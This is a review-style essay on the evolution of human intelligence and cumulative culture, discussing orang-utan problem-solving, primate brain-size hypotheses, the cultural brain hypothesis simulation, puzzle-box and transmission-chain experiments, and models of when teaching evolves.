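The two orang-utan species that Forss and colleagues tested are well suited to testing the general version of the hypothesis. In similar habitats, wild Sumatran orang-utans live closer together than Bornean ones, spend more time in company, and tolerate one another better. They also have more learned skills. The species separated about a million years ago. If the general version is right, the Sumatrans should have evolved to be better at solving problems, and they should still be better when both species grow up in the same conditions.

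Forss and colleagues tested 19 Sumatran and 14 Bornean orangutans at nine European zoos, all born in zoos and reared by their mothers. The animals worked on their own, with no humans nearby. In one task, they could see a piece of fruit behind a hole that was too small for it, and had to look away from the fruit to find a larger opening half a metre along the box. In another, they could get honey out of a bent channel only with a flexible rope, and three animals managed it, all of them Sumatran.

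The odds of solving a task were more than six times as high for a Sumatran orangutan as for a Bornean, after allowing for age, sex, group size and number of zoos lived in. This estimate is rough because there were so few animals, and its standard error allows for anything from less than twice the odds to about thirty times. The Borneans did not do better on any task, but some of the differences on single tasks were too small to rule out chance. For example, 56% of the Sumatrans and 38% of the Borneans learned that a food reward had moved from lids of one colour to lids of another.

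The Sumatran orangutans were also more patient. When Forss and colleagues served turquoise mashed potato topped with black olives, the Sumatrans took much longer to taste it. The Borneans hit, bit and pushed unfamiliar objects more often, and opened more lids of the wrong colour. Forss and colleagues suggest that caution and self-control account for the Sumatrans' success, in which case the two groups may differ less in reasoning than in their willingness to stop and look.

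The main limitation is that two species amount to a single comparison, so any other lasting difference between the islands could have caused the gap. Brain size may also have contributed, although Forss and colleagues chose these species partly because their brains are similar. Females of one Bornean subspecies have a cranial capacity 14% smaller than Sumatran females, and the zoos don't record which subspecies their animals belong to. Whitehead, Laland and colleagues (2019), in *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, report that Sumatran brains are 2–10% larger. Forss and colleagues reply that the two species' brain sizes overlap a great deal.

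If the result holds up, it links intelligence with tolerance but not with generosity, so the general version of the hypothesis could be true of a species whose members never fed or taught one another.

### What large brains are for

Comparing many species is more convincing than comparing two. Street and colleagues compared 184 primate species and found more evidence of social learning in those with larger brains and longer reproductive lives. Their methods allowed for shared ancestry, because closely related species inherit the same traits and counting each as an independent case would exaggerate the evidence. Whitehead and colleagues, who review the study, report the association but not how strong it is.

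They warn that the measures are crude. Researchers usually count published reports of social learning, which come from studies with different methods and standards. These counts can miss a lot. Researchers usually establish that animals have culture by looking for habits that differ between populations, but when Schuppli and van Schaik (2019), in *Animal cultures*, directly counted the skills that wild orang-utans learn socially, they found a far larger repertoire. Even with perfect counts, causation could run in either direction, since larger brains may have evolved for some other reason and made animals better at learning from others.

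Finding food is one candidate for that other reason. Fruit is harder to find than leaves, because trees bear it in different places at different times, and it provides more of the energy a large brain needs. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* cites an analysis in which fruit-eating predicted primate brain size better than group size did. It also cites an analysis linking larger primate brains to complex handling of objects, which is associated with using tools and extracting food from difficult places. On this account, an intelligent species need not be especially sociable.

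In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Robin Dunbar and Susanne Shultz defend a different view, the social brain hypothesis. They argue that primates form groups for protection from predators, and that an animal needs a large brain to keep a group together because it has to manage relationships and sometimes stop feeding when the others want to move. Dunbar and Shultz regard foraging skill mainly as a way to get the energy a large brain needs. They also think foraging skill can't explain the gradual differences in brain size across primates, since most species show no foraging innovations and a few show many.

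Dunbar and Shultz also object to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, arguing that the exchange of information can't explain group living, given its demands on members. Larger groups have to travel farther and compete more for food, and the stress can make females infertile. Dunbar and Shultz also cite evidence that the structure of primate groups slows the spread of new habits, and that human ancestors' stone tools stayed the same for very long periods while brains grew.

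This seems right as an objection to the idea that primates formed groups in order to learn, but the general version doesn't require that. Animals may live together because of predators, and if they then have many chances to learn from one another, selection can favour those that learn best. Dunbar and Shultz themselves allow that shared information may be a secondary benefit of group living.

Dunbar and Shultz's other evidence is weaker. They cite a study of six female baboons, in which those that ate closer to the best diet as yearlings lived longer and had more offspring. They infer that baboons learn to forage before weaning, so culture is less likely to be involved. But an infant that learns beside its mother may well be learning socially. They also note that performance on Herrmann's social tasks increases linearly with the size of the prefrontal cortex (a region at the front of the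 brain) across orang-utans, chimpanzees and humans. But this trend rests on only three species, and two of them did not differ significantly in their social scores.

*Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) offers somewhat better support. Among 96 lemurs from six species, those from species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one. The general version predicts an advantage on both, at least if larger groups give more chances to learn.

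Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers who use different measures of brain size can reach opposite conclusions from the same animals. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, pooled 44 published analyses of primate brains. Sociality, cooperative behaviour and cognitive performance were associated with absolute brain size, while diet and the pace of life were associated with brain size relative to the body.

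### Copying or outwitting

Another rival, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, also begins with social life but emphasises competition. In this hypothesis, animals that could deceive and manipulate their companions, or see through such tricks, left more offspring. Their competitors then had to become cleverer in turn, which could have enlarged human brains quickly. People would therefore have evolved the ability to understand other minds mainly to exploit them, whereas in the cultural account they evolved it mainly to learn from others.

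Baimel, Juda and colleagues (*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, 2021) tested these ideas on 280 children in Vancouver, aged about three to seven. In the game, one player divided four stickers between two baskets, the second player chose a basket, and the first player kept the stickers in the other one. Each child watched two adults play three rounds, then replaced the adult who had divided the stickers and played four rounds against the other adult.

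Some children saw an even split. Others saw a split of three and one, after which the second adult either greedily took the three stickers or kindly took the one. A control group could not see the stickers being shared out. To get as many stickers as possible, a child should divide them unevenly for a kind opponent, who would leave three, and evenly for a greedy one, who would otherwise leave only one.

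In the first round, 62% of the control group split the stickers evenly, compared with 91% of children who had seen an even split and 28% of those who had seen an uneven one. Children copied the split they had seen, whether they had learned that the opponent was kind or greedy. Over the four rounds they shifted only slightly toward the more profitable choice. Older children were more likely than younger ones to copy an uneven split, so there was no sign that children became more strategic with age.

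Before each division, the adult also performed five pointless actions, such as tapping every sticker twice and shuffling them. Children who were better at understanding other minds copied fewer of these actions, while those with higher scores for general cognitive ability copied more. Neither ability reliably predicted how well a child exploited the opponent.

Baimel and colleagues conclude that children use their understanding of others to learn selectively, as the cultural account predicts. They tried to test the Machiavellian account fairly by using a competitive game, real stickers and an opponent the child didn't know. However, the game was unfamiliar, the demonstrators were adults, and one of them was still in the room when the child played. Even a scheming child might reasonably assume that an adult knows how to play. The study also covered only one city, and people may learn to scheme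 after the age of seven.

The children copied an unfair division about as readily as a fair one. This suggests that social learning passes on whatever behaviour learners observe, so a species could be very good at it without becoming generous.

Machiavellian intelligence is also compatible with cooperation. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated evolving players with small artificial neural networks as brains. The players faced dilemmas in which both could gain from cooperating but each could be tempted to exploit the other. Selection for good decisions in these dilemmas favoured greater intelligence, and intelligent strategies then favoured still more intelligence in others. So intelligence that evolved through cooperation may still include skill at cheating.

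### Whether individual reasoning is enough

The psychologists Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker argue that other animals have mental mechanisms for particular problems, while humans also evolved a general ability to reason about cause and effect. This ability lets people invent traps, poisons and tools suited to wherever they live, which Pinker and his colleagues call living in the "cognitive niche". In this account, learning from others makes knowledge easier to acquire but matters less than individual reasoning.

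Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe cases in which intelligent people lacked local knowledge. In 1846 Sir John Franklin's ships became trapped in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The crew had an extensive library and food for three years. The island was rich in animals, and the Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for centuries. But Franklin's men did not know how to live there, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

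The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a stronger case, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. The group lost its kayaks, bows and arrows, and three-pronged fishing spears. People remembered these tools but could not make them. They could no longer hunt caribou, and their numbers declined. In about 1862 other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population then grew.

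The case also avoids the main objection to Henrich's account of Tasmania, where the only tools people are known to have given up were easy to make. Kayaks and bows are difficult to make, and the Polar Inuit clearly still had a use for them. They knew these tools were possible but failed to reinvent them for about 40 years.

Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds. But they argue that these abilities aren't enough to explain how humans spread across the world, and their cases support this. The people in those cases already had modern brains, though, so the cases can't show whether those brains grew because of culture or made culture possible.

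## A model of how culture and brain size grow together

Culture could have made brains grow, and larger brains could have made more culture possible. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Chudek and Henrich simulated evolving animals to find out when culture and brain size would each make the other grow. They wanted to explain why the braincase of the human lineage more than tripled in volume within a few million years, even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy.

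The simulation assumes that a larger brain is a burden, because it needs more food, makes birth harder and takes longer to develop. It also assumes that a larger brain can hold more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge helps an animal survive or have more offspring. The knowledge could be about finding water, making tools or deceiving rivals. The simulation records only how much of it an animal has, as a single number that can't exceed the size of the animal's brain.

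These assumptions don't favour social learning. An animal can acquire knowledge by working things out alone, by copying others, or both.

### One generation in the simulation

Each animal has a single parent and inherits four traits from it, with occasional mutations:

- the size of its brain
- how likely it is to learn socially instead of alone
- how likely it is to learn from adults other than its parent
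- how good it is at picking out the most knowledgeable adults

Each run begins with 50 groups of 10 animals, which start with a brain size of 1, no knowledge, and no tendency to copy others. Because the simulation leaves out the sexes, Muthukrishna and colleagues treat a group of 10 as roughly equivalent to 40 real animals. A run lasts 200,000 generations, which is 5 to 6 million years at human generation lengths, or about the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

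Each generation begins with births. A group whose members have average knowledge A has room for about 10A + 10 animals, so a group that knows nothing has room for 10 and a group with an average of 25 has room for 260.

The young then learn in two stages. In the first, a young animal either copies its parent or learns alone. A copier gets, on average, a fixed fraction of what its parent knows, but the results vary enough that some copiers end up knowing more than their parent. In the second stage, the animal can learn alone or copy an adult other than its parent, and it keeps the result only if that is an improvement. An animal that chooses social learning in this stage but doesn't copy another adult learns nothing. For example, if it has an 80% chance of choosing social learning and a 50% chance of then copying a non-parent, it learns alone 20% of the time, copies another adult 40% of the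 time and learns nothing the remaining 40%. Muthukrishna and colleagues gave lone learners this advantage on purpose, so that social learning would have to overcome it.

After learning, one animal in ten moves to another group and takes its knowledge with it. Some animals then die, and the survivors become the parents of the next generation.

Muthukrishna and colleagues held four other quantities constant during each run and varied them between runs:

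- Transmission fidelity (τ) is the fraction of an adult's knowledge that a copier gets on average. They tried values from 0.75 to 1.
- The efficacy of learning alone (ζ) is the fraction of its brain that a lone learner fills on average, from 0.1 to 0.9.
- The survival return on knowledge (λ) is how much knowledge reduces the risk of death, from 0 to 2. It is high in places where knowing a little gives an animal access to a lot of food.
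- Reproductive skew (φ) is how strongly births go to the most knowledgeable animals, from 0 to 1.

The last of these needs a formula. Each parent has a weight of

1 / (1 + exp(−φ(a − A)))

where a is its own knowledge and A is its group's average, and parents receive births in proportion to their weights. If φ is 0, knowledge makes no difference to who has offspring. If φ is 0.01, an animal that knows 10 units more than average can expect about 5% more offspring than an average animal. If φ is 1, it can expect almost twice as many, and an animal 10 units below average can expect almost none.

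### The cost of a large brain

An animal with a brain of size b and knowledge a dies before reproducing with probability

(b² / 10,000) × exp(−λa / b)

The first part is the risk of death for an animal that knows nothing. This risk rises with the square of brain size, reaching certainty at b = 100. The second part is the reduction in risk from knowledge. It depends on how full the brain is (a/b), not on the total amount of knowledge.

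When b is 50 and λ is 2, an animal that knows nothing has a 0.25 chance of dying. The risk falls to 0.092 if it has filled half its brain (a = 25) and to 0.034 if it has filled all of it (a = 50). An animal with a full brain of size 100 has a risk of 0.135, four times that of the animal with a full brain of size 50, although it knows twice as much.

So in this equation a larger brain never improves an animal's chances of survival, even if the animal fills it with knowledge just as fully. Knowledge lightens the burden of a larger brain but doesn't remove it. Larger brains are worth having because knowledge brings more births, both to the knowledgeable animal and to its group. Muthukrishna and colleagues also used algebra to work out a simpler version of the model, and there too the only term that pushes brain size upward comes from births.

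The simpler version also gives a rule for when copying is worthwhile. Suppose the most knowledgeable adult has filled 90% of its brain and fidelity is 0.8. A copier with a brain of the same size will fill 72% of it on average, so copying is better than learning alone if a lone learner would fill less than 72%. Animals that copy under these conditions evolve larger brains than lone learners because they fill more of their brains. But the rule assumes that some animal already has knowledge worth copying, which isn't true at the start of the simulation.

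### When culture takes off

In most runs that began with lone learners, the animals kept learning mostly alone, though some species copied a little. In a narrow range of conditions, they came to learn almost entirely by copying. Knowledge then accumulated, and selection favoured animals with larger brains that were better at learning from others. These animals accumulated still more knowledge, which allowed larger groups with more adults to copy.

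Muthukrishna and colleagues call a species' culture cumulative if an animal with an average brain would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge by learning on its own.

Transmission fidelity matters most. If the ancestors learn alone, it has to be nearly perfect, as the comparison with Boyd and Richerson's adaptive valley showed. Muthukrishna and colleagues also started some simulations with animals that always copied. These animals had nothing useful to copy, so lone learners quickly replaced them. Once the lone learners had built up some knowledge, copying became worthwhile.

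For cumulative culture to evolve, animals must be fairly good at learning on their own, but not too good. If they learn too poorly, copiers inherit little and their brains stay smaller. If they learn too well, copying has trouble getting started. This second effect comes partly from defining cumulative culture as knowledge beyond what one animal could learn on its own. Since knowledge can't exceed brain size, animals that fill 90% of their brains on their own have hardly any room for such knowledge.

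Large brains can evolve only if knowledge improves survival enough to outweigh their drawbacks. Muthukrishna and colleagues speculate that our ancestors first evolved large brains in rich forests, by learning alone, and turned to copying as an easier way to gain knowledge when the forests thinned into savannah. They haven't simulated this change. But when copiers replace lone learners in their simulation, brains shrink for a while, because copiers don't have to work things out for themselves. Brains grow again once most of the population copies.

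Cumulative culture was most common when reproductive skew (φ) was low but not zero, at around 0.01, and significantly less common at 0 and at 0.05. High skew at first produces larger brains, because there is little to copy in the early generations and the most successful animals are lone learners with large brains. With high skew, their descendants soon replace everyone else's. The population becomes uniform, and few animals still have any tendency to copy by the time copying would be useful. These populations also die out more often. When φ is 0, knowledgeable animals have no advantage in births over their groupmates, so selection for larger brains and better learning is weak.

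Few runs led to a take-off, but this doesn't show that technological minds are rare. Muthukrishna and colleagues chose which values to try, and they warn that the number of runs with each outcome reflects their choices and not the real world. They also didn't try fidelity below 0.75. The simulation still helps explain why many species copy a little and very few depend on copying.

### Comparison with real animals

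Muthukrishna and colleagues treated the final state of each simulation run as a species and calculated how the species' features correlated with one another. They then compared these correlations with those biologists had found in primates. They hadn't adjusted the simulation to fit the primate data.

| Correlation | Simulated species that mostly copy | Simulated species that mostly learn alone | Real primates |
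|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48–0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 (0.36 allowing for shared ancestry) |
| Brain size and length of youth | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of youth | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

The real correlation between brain size and group size lies between the two simulated ones. The simulation has no rule directly linking brain size to group size, but some positive correlation was likely from the start, because larger brains can hold more knowledge and groups that know more can support more members. The stronger correlation among species that copy is more informative. Muthukrishna and colleagues think it explains why biologists find a correlation in primates but not in carnivores or hoofed mammals, which do less social learning. This is reasonable, but the simulation still produces a correlation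 of 0.42 among lone learners, and biologists have found little sign of one in those animals.

The match for social learning is less impressive than it looks, because the first two rows of the table test nearly the same thing. Larger groups presumably produce more of the reports that biologists count, so Muthukrishna and colleagues multiplied each simulated species' tendency to copy by its group size. Among species that mostly copy, the resulting measure has a 0.98 correlation with group size.

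The simulation does worst on the length of youth. Among species that copy a moderate amount, the category in which Muthukrishna and colleagues place chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, the correlation between brain size and length of youth was −0.08, too close to zero to be meaningful. They reply that the comparison is imperfect because their measure is how often the young copy adults other than their parents. They think this corresponds to adolescence, the time between sexual maturity and having offspring, whereas the primate data cover the whole period from weaning onward. That seems a fair reply, but it means the primate data provide little support for the model's explanation of long childhoods.

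In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Muthukrishna and a different group of colleagues later tested the model's predictions for animals that learn alone, using octopuses, squid and their relatives. They found that the animals' surroundings, not their social lives, explained their brain sizes. This fits the model, but it also fits the older idea that large brains evolved for finding food.

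This flexibility is a weakness of the broad hypothesis that brains evolved to store knowledge of any kind. If large brains go with social learning in one group of animals and with solitary problem-solving in another, both findings support it. The claim about a take-off is easier to test because it specifies conditions. Muthukrishna and colleagues say that either claim could be true without the other.

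### Other models of the same growth

PsyPost describes a rival simulation that produces large brains without any culture. It models how a growing human divides energy between the brain and other needs. In one scenario, a person had to hunt or gather food alone, with some help from their mother while young. The simulated brain still became as large as those of ancient humans, and it grew at the slow rate of modern human brains. If this is right, we can't conclude from the size of fossil skulls that culture drove the growth. But a person with a brain that large wouldn't necessarily invent pottery or more advanced technology such as rockets.

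In another energy model, by González-Forero and Gardner, human brains emerge when about 60% of the challenges come from the environment, 30% require cooperation and 10% come from competition between groups. Competition between individuals plays little part. Muthukrishna and colleagues see this as compatible with their own results, where a high return on knowledge and low reproductive skew favour a take-off, but the two models are too different to compare directly.

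Another problem with the 2018 simulation is that Muthukrishna and colleagues set its most important variable, transmission fidelity, by hand. The simulation can therefore show what happens when animals copy accurately, but not why they would evolve to do so. They expect evolution to increase fidelity under the right conditions, and they list this as something to test next. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* suggests that the kind of learning matters as well as its accuracy. In earlier models that it reviews, knowledge failed to accumulate when learners sampled evidence and drew their own conclusions, but could accumulate when they received beliefs directly. Animals might therefore get better at the first kind of learning without ever approaching the second.

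### How cooperation enters the model

The simulation has no variable for helping or altruism. Animals never share food, teach or punish anyone, and they have no motives. Adults can't refuse to be copied, and they lose no time by being watched. The knowledge can be about anything, so the results would be the same if every animal were learning to cheat its neighbours.

Cooperation may still affect the simulation indirectly, because accurate copying may depend on it. The paper's supplement lists social tolerance, teaching and the learner's own mental abilities among the things that transmission fidelity could include. A species could therefore reach high fidelity because its adults are patient or because its young are very good at imitation. The simulation can't distinguish these cases, but premise 2 depends on the difference.

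Low reproductive skew is another possible connection, which Muthukrishna and colleagues associate with mostly monogamous societies, cooperative breeding, and customs of sharing that spread the benefits of one member's skill. But φ measures only how much knowledge affects who has offspring. In a troop where the strongest male fathers most of the infants, skew is high in the ordinary sense, yet φ could be near zero if his strength has nothing to do with what he knows. So the simulation doesn't really test how a dominance hierarchy like that of chimpanzees would affect culture. Some researchers think human mating customs come from culture, in which case low skew might be a result of the take-off as well as a cause.

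The other two connections are group size and learning from non-parents. An animal that learns something useful makes room in its group for other animals' offspring, but this isn't prosocial behaviour by Kopp and colleagues' definition, because the animal doesn't intend the benefit. Learning from non-parents requires adults to let other animals' young come close. In real life, adults might have a reason to keep their skills secret, particularly where skew is high and the learner's offspring will compete with their own. If the simulation allowed secrecy, high skew might harm culture even more than it already does.

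The simulation also covers only the early part of this process. Brains can't grow forever, partly because babies with larger heads are harder to deliver. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that knowledge eventually outgrew any single brain, so people had to specialise. They also note that growing populations tend to split up, so they see staying connected and cooperative as a challenge most societies have faced. Too much contact can also be harmful, because a mediocre solution may spread before anyone develops a better one. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900 and largely disappeared after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908.

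Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, give cooperation a more direct role. Their simulated animals occasionally invent useful but mentally demanding behaviours that others can learn. Brains and culture were more likely to drive each other upward when some of these behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group. With this mixture, the process could also occur under varying levels of migration and of competition between groups. This is evidence that cooperative behaviour can help a take-off, though Markov and Markov don't describe it as a requirement. Behaviour that benefits a group can also harm outsiders, as when the group raids its neighbours.

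## Whether accumulating culture requires helping and sharing

Premise 2 is that cumulative culture needed cooperative social learning. A simulation in which helpful behaviour makes a take-off more likely doesn't establish this, because something else might have the same effect.

Different kinds of prosociality could help culture accumulate in different ways. Tolerance lets a learner come close enough to watch. Teaching makes transmission more accurate, since a teacher can correct mistakes the learner wouldn't notice. Sharing rewards may keep learners interested in a task they can't yet do. Concern for others' welfare could motivate all of this, although people also have other reasons to teach and share.

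### A puzzle box for children, chimpanzees and monkeys

In the best-known test, *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) compared eight explanations of why cumulative culture is so rare outside our species. Four were things that humans do more than other animals: teaching, using language, imitating and being prosocial. The other four were obstacles that other animals might face. Thieves might discourage inventors, dominant animals might monopolize resources, the group might ignore low-ranking inventors, and animals might settle for the first solution that works.

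The researchers built a box with a sliding door and three stages, each with a better reward than the last. Pushing the door aside uncovered a chute with the first reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further to the second, and turning a dial let it slide further still to the third. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children got bigger and more attractive stickers at each stage. Two sets of controls let two individuals work side by side.

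The children were three- and four-year-olds from nurseries in Fife, Scotland. The chimpanzees lived at a research centre in Texas and the capuchin monkeys at one in Strasbourg.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 35, in 8 groups | 33, in 4 groups | 1 group (22 one year, 18 the next) |
| Time with the box | 2.5 hours per group | 30 hours per group | 53 hours |
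| Got as far as stage 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reached stage 3 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

In each of four more groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to solve all three stages. Her companions did not do much better than chimpanzees in groups without a trained female.

The children also behaved differently. They told each other what to do 23 times ("push that button there") and gave away stickers 215 times. The chimpanzees and monkeys never voluntarily gave a companion food, and chimpanzee mothers took food from their young more often than the young took it from them. Only the children were more likely than not to repeat the move they had just seen someone make.

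Children who received more of this support got further:

| Stage reached | Children | Received teaching | Mostly copied what they saw | Received stickers from others | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The stage a child reached correlated at 0.60 with the teaching they received, 0.54 with the gifts they received, and 0.41 with how much they copied.

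Dean and colleagues found little support for the four obstacles. Low-ranking animals had as many companions nearby when they worked the box as high-ranking ones did, and chimpanzees kept trying the other controls after they had solved stage 1. Individuals that suffered more theft did better, probably because they had more to steal. These results count a little against Migliano and Vinicius's view that hierarchy keeps chimpanzees from learning. However, the groups were captive, and having a companion within a metre and a half is a crude measure of attention.

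Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and prosociality were directly responsible for the children's success. They thought another factor was unlikely to explain the correlations, because the child who teaches or gives is a different child from the one who learns. A clever child might copy well and solve the box, for example, but cleverness wouldn't make other children hand over stickers. Enthusiasm might still explain the correlations, because a child who stays beside the box all session will probably see more, hear more instructions and get more stickers than one who wanders off to play.

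### The same box without any help

In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) ran a test missing from the original study by giving the box to children on their own. Dean and Kendal, from the original team, also worked on the new study. The 35 children were aged three to five, and each had 20 minutes with the box, whereas the groups had had five half-hour sessions. An adult played a warm-up game with each child and offered general encouragement, but nobody showed the child what to do.

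Some of the children reached stage 3, so support from other children wasn't necessary. In the original study, the 11 children who got no support never reached stage 3, but this was weak evidence that support is needed. Reindl and colleagues point out that these children were few, may have been uninterested, and had to compete with the rest of the group for a turn.

How this affects the original conclusion depends partly on the definition of cumulative culture. The box is still a fair test under Mesoudi and Thornton's minimal definition, but not under definitions that require the final skill to be beyond what anyone could invent alone. Reindl and colleagues say the role of social support needs further testing.

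The follow-up contradicts the claim that children needed teaching and sharing to solve the box, though the correlations among the children still hold, as does the observation that only the children taught and gave things away. It also makes the gap between the species harder to interpret. If a four-year-old can solve the box alone in 20 minutes, the chimpanzees may have failed because they were worse at that sort of puzzle, and being in a more generous group might not have helped them.

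A harder box gave a different result. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes an experiment by McGuigan and colleagues in which the third and fourth levels required children to make a tool. Groups of children reached these levels, but children working alone did not. The groups and the lone children had different amounts of time, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It also can't show whether the groups succeeded through generosity or by having more inventors to watch.

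### Baskets and knots

In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) gave adults five minutes each to make a basket that could carry as much dry rice as possible, using materials such as newspaper, string, bubble wrap, drinking straws and rubber bands. Each person then carried the rice five metres to a bowl on a scale.

Each of three conditions had ten chains of six people. In the first, people could inspect earlier baskets and learn how much rice each had carried, but couldn't see anyone build one. In the second, they watched others build but didn't learn how much rice the baskets carried. In the third, people who had already made a basket stayed to advise the next builder. Another ten people worked alone and made six baskets each.

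Baskets improved in all four conditions, and the amount of improvement did not differ significantly between them. The last basket carried more than the first for all ten people who worked alone, in eight of the ten chains that saw only finished baskets, in eight that watched baskets being made, and in seven that had teachers. People who saw only finished baskets copied less faithfully, changing the materials more from one basket to the next, but their baskets still improved. People also made more changes when the previous basket had done badly, which suggests that they were judging designs as well as copying them.

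Teaching did make the baskets sturdier. Excluding the first basket in each chain, 1 of 50 baskets broke in the chains with teachers, compared with 10 of 50 where people watched and 14 of 50 where they saw only finished baskets. Six of the ten best final baskets also came from chains with teachers.

So for a simple object, teaching is useful, but people can manage without it. Two details limit what we can learn about goodwill from the experiment. The experimenters told people how much the earlier baskets had carried, so even those who learned from finished objects had honest information that rivals might have kept to themselves. The teachers also had a financial reason to teach, since the three best groups won a prize of £60.

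Teaching can make more difference with harder skills. In *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017) asked 115 students to tie one of four knots and scored the results from 1 to 5. One group had a finished knot and a picture of it, a second also had step-by-step pictures, and a third had all of this plus a classmate who had just learned the knot and could teach it. Nearly everyone succeeded with the two easy knots. With a difficult rescue knot, the first group averaged 2.7, the second 2.0 and the third 4.6. With a difficult knot for securing loads, the averages were 3.3, 4.3 and 5.0.

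Other experiments support the same conclusion. Caldwell and colleagues describe one, by Morgan and colleagues, in which skill at making stone tools survived better in chains of people who could teach and talk than in chains of people who could only watch others or inspect their tools. Even teaching only slowed the loss, because the skill was so hard. In an experiment by Wasielewski, people built structures out of clay and reeds to support a weight, and the structures improved only when people could watch others build. But the people who saw only finished structures didn't know how well these had worked, which Zwirner and Thornton think may have put them at an unfair disadvantage.

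All of these tasks are small enough for one person to practise. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that people who repeated a task alone greatly outperformed chains of people given the same total time. Laboratory chains can therefore show which kinds of learning preserve a skill, but they can't reproduce how knowledge builds up beyond what any single person could match. The results on knots and stone tools are the best available clue to what such knowledge requires, and they point to teaching.

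### Did sharing goals come first?

The most ambitious version of premise 2 is shared intentionality theory, developed by Tomasello and his colleagues. Shared intentionality is the set of skills and motives that let people share goals and attention, such as when two people carry a table. The theory holds that apes only ever pursue their own goals. It proposes that a changing climate about 400,000 years ago forced our ancestors to hunt and scavenge large animals together, and they came to depend on cooperation. Later, as groups grew, people adopted shared conventions, copied them faithfully and taught them, which made cumulative culture possible.

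The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* collects evidence against this sharp divide. Several chimpanzees and an orang-utan learned to copy human actions on command, including actions that were new to them. Wild chimpanzees with healthy hands copied the odd way a companion with crippled hands scratched himself.

Apes don't seem to over-imitate, which means copying actions that plainly contribute nothing to the result. According to the theory, over-imitation is a sign that children want to share something with the person they are copying. But Aka children, whose families hunt and gather in the Congo Basin, hardly do it, whereas the children of their farming neighbours, the Ngandu, do. The Ngandu expect children to defer to their elders, while the Aka rarely tell anyone what to do. So children may learn to over-imitate in societies that value obedience,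 which has little to do with kindness.

In some experiments, apes are also less selfish than the theory implies. In one, chimpanzees could pick tokens that fed only themselves or tokens that also fed a partner, and they strongly favoured the second kind when a partner was there. They were more likely to choose it if the partner begged and less likely if the partner harassed them. In another, chimpanzees pressed buttons that gave juice to their groupmates but not to themselves, and they did this more in the more tolerant groups.

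Young children can be stingy. In an American study, children gave their friends an average of 1.4 out of ten pieces of a favourite food. When researchers watched three- and six-year-olds in Mexico and Canada, other children helped in response to only about 9% of the needs that a child expressed. The review also describes a study of eight cultural groups, in which children became more like the adults around them by about the age of ten. Adults in some groups chose to benefit another person as well as themselves about 20% of the time, while adults in others did so 78% of the time.

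The review acknowledges that it is selective and that humans cooperate far more than chimpanzees do. Its evidence still challenges the view that generosity had to come before cumulative culture. If people learn much of their generosity from their society, some of it is a product of culture and can't have been needed for culture to start accumulating.

### When teaching pays

A similar question about order arises for teaching. Teaching is rare in nature, and clever species don't seem to do more of it. Ants and meerkats teach, while chimpanzees appear to do little or none. Fogarty, Strimling and Laland (2011), in *The Evolution of Teaching*, built a model to explain this. Some animals carry a genetic tendency to teach, and each young animal has an older tutor, who may be a relative. The young animal can learn a skill alone, by copying its tutor, or from its tutor's teaching. If teachers are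 rare to begin with, they spread when

r × i × (T − S) × (cw − 1) > (A + iS) × w(1 − c) + k

The symbols mean the following:

- r is how closely tutor and pupil are related (0.5 for a parent and child).
- i is the share of animals that have the skill.
- T and S are a pupil's chances of learning from a skilled tutor who does or doesn't teach, and A is the chance of learning alone.
- w is the factor by which the skill multiplies an animal's fitness.
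- c is the fraction of its fitness that a skilled animal keeps after spending time on teaching.
- k is the fixed cost of being able to teach.

The left side is the gain to animals that carry the tendency to teach, since they are more likely than others to have had a relative who taught them. The right side is what teachers lose.

Suppose the skill raises fitness by half, teaching lowers a skilled animal's fitness by 8.5%, k is 0.01, T is 0.9 and r is 0.5. Suppose also that a pupil is as likely to learn alone as by copying a skilled tutor.

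| Chance of learning alone, and of learning by copying | Share with the skill | Gain | Loss | Does teaching spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% each | 8% | 0.012 | 0.017 | No |
| 20% each | 36% | 0.047 | 0.045 | Barely |
| 40% each | 79% | 0.074 | 0.101 | No |

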